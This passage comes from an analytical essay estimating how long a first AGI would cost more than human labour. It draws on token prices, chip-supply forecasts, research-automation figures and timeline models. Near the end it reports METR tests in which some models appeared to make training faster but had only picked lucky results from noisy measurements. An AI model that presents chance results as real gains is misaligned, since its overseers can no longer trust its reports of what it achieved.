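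Habit explains some of this spending. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, a security chief at the software company Domino Data Lab says that a surprising number of people use models like Fable or Astra to write emails. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), based on spending by American businesses that use Ramp's payment software, reports that some companies now make cheaper models the default because those models perform well enough.

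This pattern of use is another reason to assume a lower rate for an AGI than for benchmark scores.

### Long jobs need a lot of memory

An AGI on a month-long job would have to keep track of far more text than a chatbot does, and today's agents already process long inputs. In Quilici and colleagues' recorded sessions, the median request to DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 input tokens and produced 413 output tokens. One request in ten had at least 272,000 input tokens.

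Long conversations also make batching less effective. In Epoch AI's model, larger batches stop helping at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts and at about 130 users with 25,000-token prompts. In practice, a server may run out of memory for the conversations' caches before it reaches those batch sizes.

Adding memory increases the room for conversations more than proportionally, because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on both, the B300 server held about 43 million tokens of conversation and the B200 server held 22 million. But the B300 also costs more, and the two chips performed about equally per dollar.

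Servers can move older text to ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower. The B200 server found 73% of the text it needed in its fast memory and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. But the older H200 chips became unreasonably slow when they relied on ordinary memory to serve many users.

An agent can also avoid holding everything in memory at once by summarising its earlier work or giving parts of the job to subagents. But a summary may leave out a detail the agent later needs, causing it to redo work or make a mistake. Memory is therefore likely to make long jobs more expensive at launch, but it need not stop their cost from falling. Compressed caches and more efficient attention have already reduced the problem a great deal.

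### Epoch AI's forecast of a chip shortage

Even if an AGI became cheap to run, a shortage of chips could keep its price high. Suppose the AGI costs $300 to do an hour of human work, and its developer has enough chips to sell 10,000 of these hours a day. If buyers would pay $2,000 an hour for all of them, the price will be about $2,000. Halving the running cost would then raise the developer's profit without lowering the price, unless the same chips could now run more copies.

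In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce and how many tokens people would want. It based the supply estimate on the 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that every rack ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second. After correcting its calculations to match the test runs, it estimated that a GB200 rack could produce about 400,000 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts. It estimated that all the racks together could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of that length, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

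The demand estimate relies on heavy users. Reports suggested that Meta's employees were each using the equivalent of about a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers up to $300 worth a day, which would buy 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Total use at Google and across all providers was growing about 10-fold a year, while the supply of computing was growing about 3.4-fold.

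At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold each year. Under the highest demand figure, there would be too few chips in about 18 months if all prompts were 8,000 tokens long, and in under five months if they were 25,000 tokens long. With 128,000-token prompts, there might already be too few. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. It expected large models to become more expensive per token and everyday users to move to smaller models, which would soon be as good as the large models then available.

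Two of the assumptions probably exaggerate the shortage. The model treats each request as a single turn of all new text, but agents mostly re-read text that the server has stored. If 95% of a 128,000-token prompt is cached, only 6,400 tokens are new. The chips could then serve many more such requests than Epoch AI calculated, if they have enough memory. Extrapolating from Meta and Apple is also doubtful. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm spent $16.32.

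Later figures from Epoch AI's *AI chips* show that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than the 3.4-fold growth the forecast assumed. But capacity for running agents has been growing faster than computing power.

### Prices in a tight market

So far, the average token has become cheaper. On OpenRouter, the average price fell from 77 cents per million tokens in January 2025 to 14 cents in late September 2026, or about 2.8-fold a year. In Ramp's figures for American businesses, the price fell at almost the same rate in 2026, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents about six months later. In October, the average fell another 21%.

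These averages do not hold ability fixed. They fall when customers switch to weaker models or reuse more stored text, and the models also improved over the period. The 2.8-fold rate therefore does not estimate the yearly cost factor, but it does show that demand has not raised the average price buyers pay per token.

Chips were scarce throughout. In July, the Los Angeles Times reported that the best AI chips and high-bandwidth memory had sold out for the rest of the year (*With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile*, 2026). Some of the shortage led to failed requests instead of higher prices. OpenRouter reported that during one capacity shortage, some of the worst-affected providers completed as few as 18% of requests on the first attempt.

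As Epoch AI predicted, many users moved to cheaper models, but the frontier models also became cheaper. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that Anthropic cut its prices and that OpenAI halved those of GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks competition between the leading companies is the main reason. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* adds that large customers can negotiate further discounts.

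Spending by Ramp's customers has grown much more slowly than their use of tokens. It rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% over August and September together and 1.65% in October. Since prices fell 21% in October, that small rise in spending implies that these businesses bought nearly 30% more tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 10-fold growth in demand partly reflects a response to cheaper tokens, so it overstates how much demand would grow at a fixed price.

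The chip shortage may still be raising margins. If more chips had been available in early 2026, Anthropic might have had to accept a lower margin. Prices can fall during a shortage if running costs fall faster than margins rise, as seems to have happened.

A first AGI would have fewer competitors than today's models, so a shortage could matter more. Buyers resist high prices when something nearly as good is available. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the month after its release, Claude Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. The paper treats this as a new upper bound on what businesses will pay. They would probably pay more for an AGI that could do jobs no other model could, but older models would hold down the price of its other work.

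Fortune (2026) reports that a vice president at Nvidia said his team's computing costs far more than its employees. If a single developer had the only AGI and enough customers willing to pay this much for computing, the price could stay above a human wage well after the running cost had fallen below it. The developer would not have to pay that price for its own use, although each hour it used the AGI for research would be an hour it could have sold.

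### Putting an AGI to work on its own costs

A developer could also use its AGI to find savings faster. Much of this work suits AI well because a program can check whether rewritten serving software produces the same output in less time.

The work could pay for itself even if the AGI was very expensive. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $4.8 billion a year on serving customers. A 20% saving on that would be worth about $950 million a year. At the pessimistic launch cost of $10,000 per hour of human work, the same money would buy 95,000 hours, equivalent to about 48 researchers working for a year. A team of that size could plausibly find such a saving, and its own running cost would fall as it made the system cheaper.

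The most direct evidence that an AI can cut its own running costs is OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol did so, by about 30% if the savings OpenAI lists don't overlap. No outsider has checked this, and OpenAI does not say how much human engineers contributed or how long they would have taken alone. A 30% saving also lowers the cost by a factor of only 1.4, so gains of that size would have to recur many times a year to make much difference to how fast costs fall overall.

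Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Mint, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But the cost of serving Claude did not fall 45 times faster. The amount of code is a poor measure of efficiency, and writing code may never have been what limited the research.

Faster research would mainly affect algorithms. If an AGI doubled the pace of progress in algorithms, their yearly factor would rise from about 3.2 to about 10 (3.2 squared), and the combined factor for algorithms and chips would rise from 4.6 to nearly 15. The AGI could not speed up progress in chips as quickly, because factories take years to build and new designs take time to manufacture.

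Even doubling the pace of algorithmic progress may be difficult. Researchers have to test most ideas by training models, which requires the same scarce chips that would run the AGI. They would also have to confirm that each cheaper version still worked on long jobs, and some of those tests would take weeks however many AI researchers were available. Because progress could speed up, rates of 10- to 20-fold a year remain plausible, but the evidence is too thin to make them the central estimate.

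## Estimating how long a first AGI would stay too expensive

Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour, and the expensive period ends when an AGI can do an hour of that person's work for $100. The table applies the formula from the first section to three launch costs and four yearly cost factors.

| Launch cost per hour of human work | 3-fold fall a year | 5-fold | 13-fold | 40-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
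| $10 (a tenth of human cost) | None | None | None | None |
| $1,000 (10 times human cost) | 25 months | 17 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| $100,000 (1,000 times human cost) | 75 months | 52 months | 32 months | 22 months |

The waits in the bottom row are three times as long as those in the middle row because the cost has to fall tenfold three times instead of once. The middle estimates from earlier sections are a launch cost of 3 times human cost and a 5-fold yearly fall. With those estimates, the first AGI would stay too expensive for about 8 months.

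The ranges around those estimates also give rough probabilities. Suppose the logarithm of the launch cost follows a bell curve that matches the earlier 80% range of 0.1 to 100 times human cost, and the yearly factor by which the cost falls has a 40% chance of being 5, a 30% chance of being 2 and a 30% chance of being 20. The chance of no expensive period is then about one in three. The chance that the period lasts more than a year is about 40%, more than two years about 24%, and more than five years about 6%. Nearly all of that 6% comes from cases where the cost only halves each year.

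The bottom row can be checked against the o3 preview, which cost about 900 times as much as a person. Reaching its score stayed expensive for 12 to 14 months, which is shorter than the estimate from any of the four rates. If a first AGI, like the o3 preview, is expensive because it makes hundreds of repeated attempts, it could become affordable sooner than the table's estimates.

### Which inputs matter most

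The human wage is the best-supported input, and errors in it change the estimate little. If costs fall 5-fold a year, using a wage of $150 an hour instead of $100 shortens the wait by about three months. Researchers have measured the yearly fall in cost many times, but mostly on short tests, so applying the 5-fold figure to an AGI's work is a judgement. The launch cost is the closest to a guess, because nobody has built the system.

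Unfortunately, the launch cost also affects the wait most. If the cost falls 5-fold a year, the wait is zero at the bottom of the launch cost's 80% range and 34 months at the top. If the launch cost is 3 times human cost, slowing the yearly fall from 20-fold to 2-fold lengthens the wait from 4 months to 19. The rate matters much more if the launch cost is very high. At 1,000 times human cost, the same slowdown lengthens it from 28 months to 10 years.

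The table also leaves out the time people spend checking the AGI's work. If checking costs $50 for each hour of human work, the AGI's running cost has to fall to $50 instead of $100, which adds about five months at the 5-fold rate.

### Too expensive to sell, but not too expensive to run

Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If an AGI cost $3,000 to do an hour of human work, 1% of that spending ($400 million) would buy about 133,000 hours, or a year's work from 67 full-time workers. Hiring people for the same work at $100 an hour would cost about $13 million, so the developer would save the AGI for work it valued very highly.

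AI research is the most likely candidate, because a better training method or faster serving software can make all the developer's chips more productive, while an hour of accounting helps only one client. The 67 workers would make up for the 1% of the computing they use if they made the other 99% about 1% more productive.

METR (2026) estimated the cost of such improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that cutting the training time by another 1% takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. At $3,000 per hour of human-equivalent work, an AGI would cost $48,000 to make the same improvement. That is a lot to spend on a model that trains in under two minutes, but a 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million. Some of the contest's discoveries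 carry over to larger models. For example, its contributors invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that developers have since widely adopted.

The price of labour also matters less when experiments are expensive. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to find out whether a new pre-training method works at full scale. Suppose a project needs $5 million of experiments and 1,000 hours of work. It would cost $5.1 million with people at $100 an hour and $8 million with an AGI at $3,000 an hour. The total is 57% higher with the AGI, although its labour costs thirty times as much.

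OpenAI's spending suggests that a developer would use its best system for research early. The company's median researcher used almost no agent time at the start of 2026 and more than $600 worth a day, at list prices, by mid-August. Spending has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Willison (2026) guesses that a steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were making heavy use of the model more than a month before customers could buy it.

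But 67 workers would not transform a company's research. Progress depends on computing as well as labour, so extra labour speeds it up less than proportionally. METR (2026), which analyses how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, guesses that overall research would go twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. For a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, that is like adding 2,500 more. At $3,000 an hour, the added AI workers would cost $15 billion a year, or 38% of Anthropic's computing budget, and experiments need part of that budget too. At $300 an hour, they would cost under 4% of the budget.

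The developer might not have to wait long for that. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year. If that growth continued while the AGI's cost fell 5-fold a year, the same share of the budget would buy 20 times as much work after a year. The cost of the 2,500 workers would then fall from 38% of the budget to 4% in about nine months.

### How other forecasts treat the delay

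Some forecasts include affordability in the milestone they predict. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the part of the AI 2027 scenario about automating programming, predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". The system must be able to do any coding task the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers using 5% of its computing, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

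This is a much stricter test than matching a wage. For Anthropic, 5% of computing spending would be about $2 billion a year. If the company had 1,000 research engineers, again a made-up number, the copies would have to do the work of at least 900,000 people for that money. The equivalent of an hour of human work could therefore cost at most about $1.10.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how long it would take to reach that point from a system that does the same work at human cost and speed. The medians are 6.9 months for Lifland, 6 months for Jurkovic, and 13.5 months for forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% range runs from one month to four years, and the others' ranges extend to three years. These estimates assume progress at the 2024 pace, so the time would be shorter if AI had sped up research by then.

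The medians imply fast progress. If cost had to fall only 30-fold and reaching the required speed took no extra time, Lifland's median would imply a 370-fold fall in cost per year and FutureSearch's a 21-fold fall. At 5-fold a year, the 30-fold fall would take 25 months. Lifland used Epoch AI's early price trends, which showed a median fall of 50-fold a year. He also used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The cost of achieving a given score on it fell about tenfold in four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He later discounted the RE-Bench figure because the improvement between those versions was unusually large.

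According to a December 2025 correction on Lifland and Jurkovic's page, Lifland had mixed up cost and speed. Making one worker 30 times faster is more useful than hiring 30 workers, because some steps have to wait for others. The correction equates that speedup with hiring 900 workers. Also running 30 times as many copies brings the required increase in labour to 27,000-fold. On that basis he would have estimated 1.9 years from Epoch AI's data or 0.7 years from RE-Bench, instead of 6.9 months.

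All these estimates formally start after the expensive period has ended, because the milestone they start from already requires a system to run at human cost. Jurkovic nevertheless guessed that the first systems with a superhuman coder's abilities would need a 10- to 100-fold cost reduction to become cheaper than an engineer. At the tenfold yearly fall he cites, that reduction alone would take one to two years, longer than his median for the whole gap. He also thought developers might keep running costs low throughout, making the system cheap from the start.

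The same group's later forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), replaced the superhuman coder with an easier milestone, the "automated coder". An automated coder can replace all of a project's human programmers while using at most 5% of the project's computing. A developer that needed half of its chips to automate its programming would not reach the milestone until that share fell tenfold, which would take 17 months at the 5-fold rate, or about 9 if its computing also grew 4-fold a year.

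This model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the AI 2027 forecast. The largest reason given for the later date is a smaller speed-up from AI doing part of the research along the way. Changes in the expected cost of running the system are not among the main reasons.

Ord's argument implies that forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizons without limiting the budget leave out any period when AGI is too expensive to run. Extrapolating revenue has the opposite bias. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a simple version, in which the frontier companies' revenue keeps growing 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Customers would have to find the systems affordable by then, so this date would come after any expensive period and could be years after the first AGI.

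### What an expensive period would change

In his paper for Forethought, Ord suggests that safety researchers could study an expensive AGI, and its developer could show it to world leaders, before it transformed society. At $3,000 an hour, testing the AGI on a hundred 40-hour jobs would cost $12 million, which many governments could afford.

Ord also points out that a thief who stole such a system would still have to pay for the computing to run it, so it would be less worth stealing. Releasing it for download would be less dangerous for the same reason. But rich users could buy better answers than everyone else. Laws that identify models by how much computing was used to train them might also miss the system. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a model below that could still become very capable through long reasoning.

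The time for study could be short, since the middle estimate above is only 8 months. To study the system, outsiders would also have to know it existed. A developer might keep an expensive AGI private while it trained a cheaper one, as Gwern expects. OpenAI says companies should have to report publicly on their progress toward AI that improves itself. Without such a rule, governments might first hear of an AGI when it was already cheap enough to sell.

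The main objection to Ord's argument is that a few copies could matter before the system was affordable. A high price would delay a cyberattack much less than it would delay effects that need millions of copies, such as replacing office workers. If breaking into a bank took the equivalent of 100 hours of skilled work, running the AGI for the attack would cost $300,000, which a government or a large criminal group could pay. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a similar risk.

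A few hundred copies might also be enough to do much of the useful research. Mantell and Stewart write that Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard growth models wrongly assume research can be divided among any number of workers. If he is right, millions of AI researchers would speed up progress less than those models predict. But the developer would also lose less progress by having only a few hundred, because each additional copy would contribute less than the one before.

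OpenAI says an automated researcher could work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. While the AGI was still expensive, the developer would have to divide its limited AGI hours between this work and making the AGI cheaper. Hours spent reducing the cost would also shorten the time others had to study the AGI.

Restricting the AGI's use would not necessarily slow AI research as a whole. In August, new security rules limited where OpenAI could run GPT-6 Astra. The following week, the chips allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A developer that paused work on an expensive AGI could move its chips to other projects, unless the pause covered those too.

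### Errors that distort these estimates

When work requires experiments as well as tokens, its total cost falls by less than token prices do. In METR's tests of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments are 80% of the cost, making tokens ten times cheaper reduces the total by 18%. METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently, so the share might be lower in practice, but an AGI doing research would still need experiments.

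Comparing a new frontier model with an old cheap one can make AI seem to be getting more expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twenty times as much per output token as GPT-3.5 did in March 2023, but GPT-3.5's level of performance has become far cheaper since then.

Failed work can look like progress. In METR's tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made training faster, but when METR retested their final programs, it found no improvement over the starting point. The models had picked lucky results from noisy measurements. Even for the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes, which makes the cost per acceptable change about 1.4 times the cost per change. Allowing for such problems, METR estimates that agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to $3,000, and that some agents were not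 more cost-effective on any budget.

The threshold can also move while the AGI's cost is falling. An AGI's competitors will include people who use cheaper AI tools. If those tools halved the cost of an hour of human work every year, an AGI that launched at 10 times human cost and became 5 times cheaper each year would need 30 months to match them, instead of 17. A developer's own threshold will probably rise, because a growing budget lets it pay for more hours at the same price.
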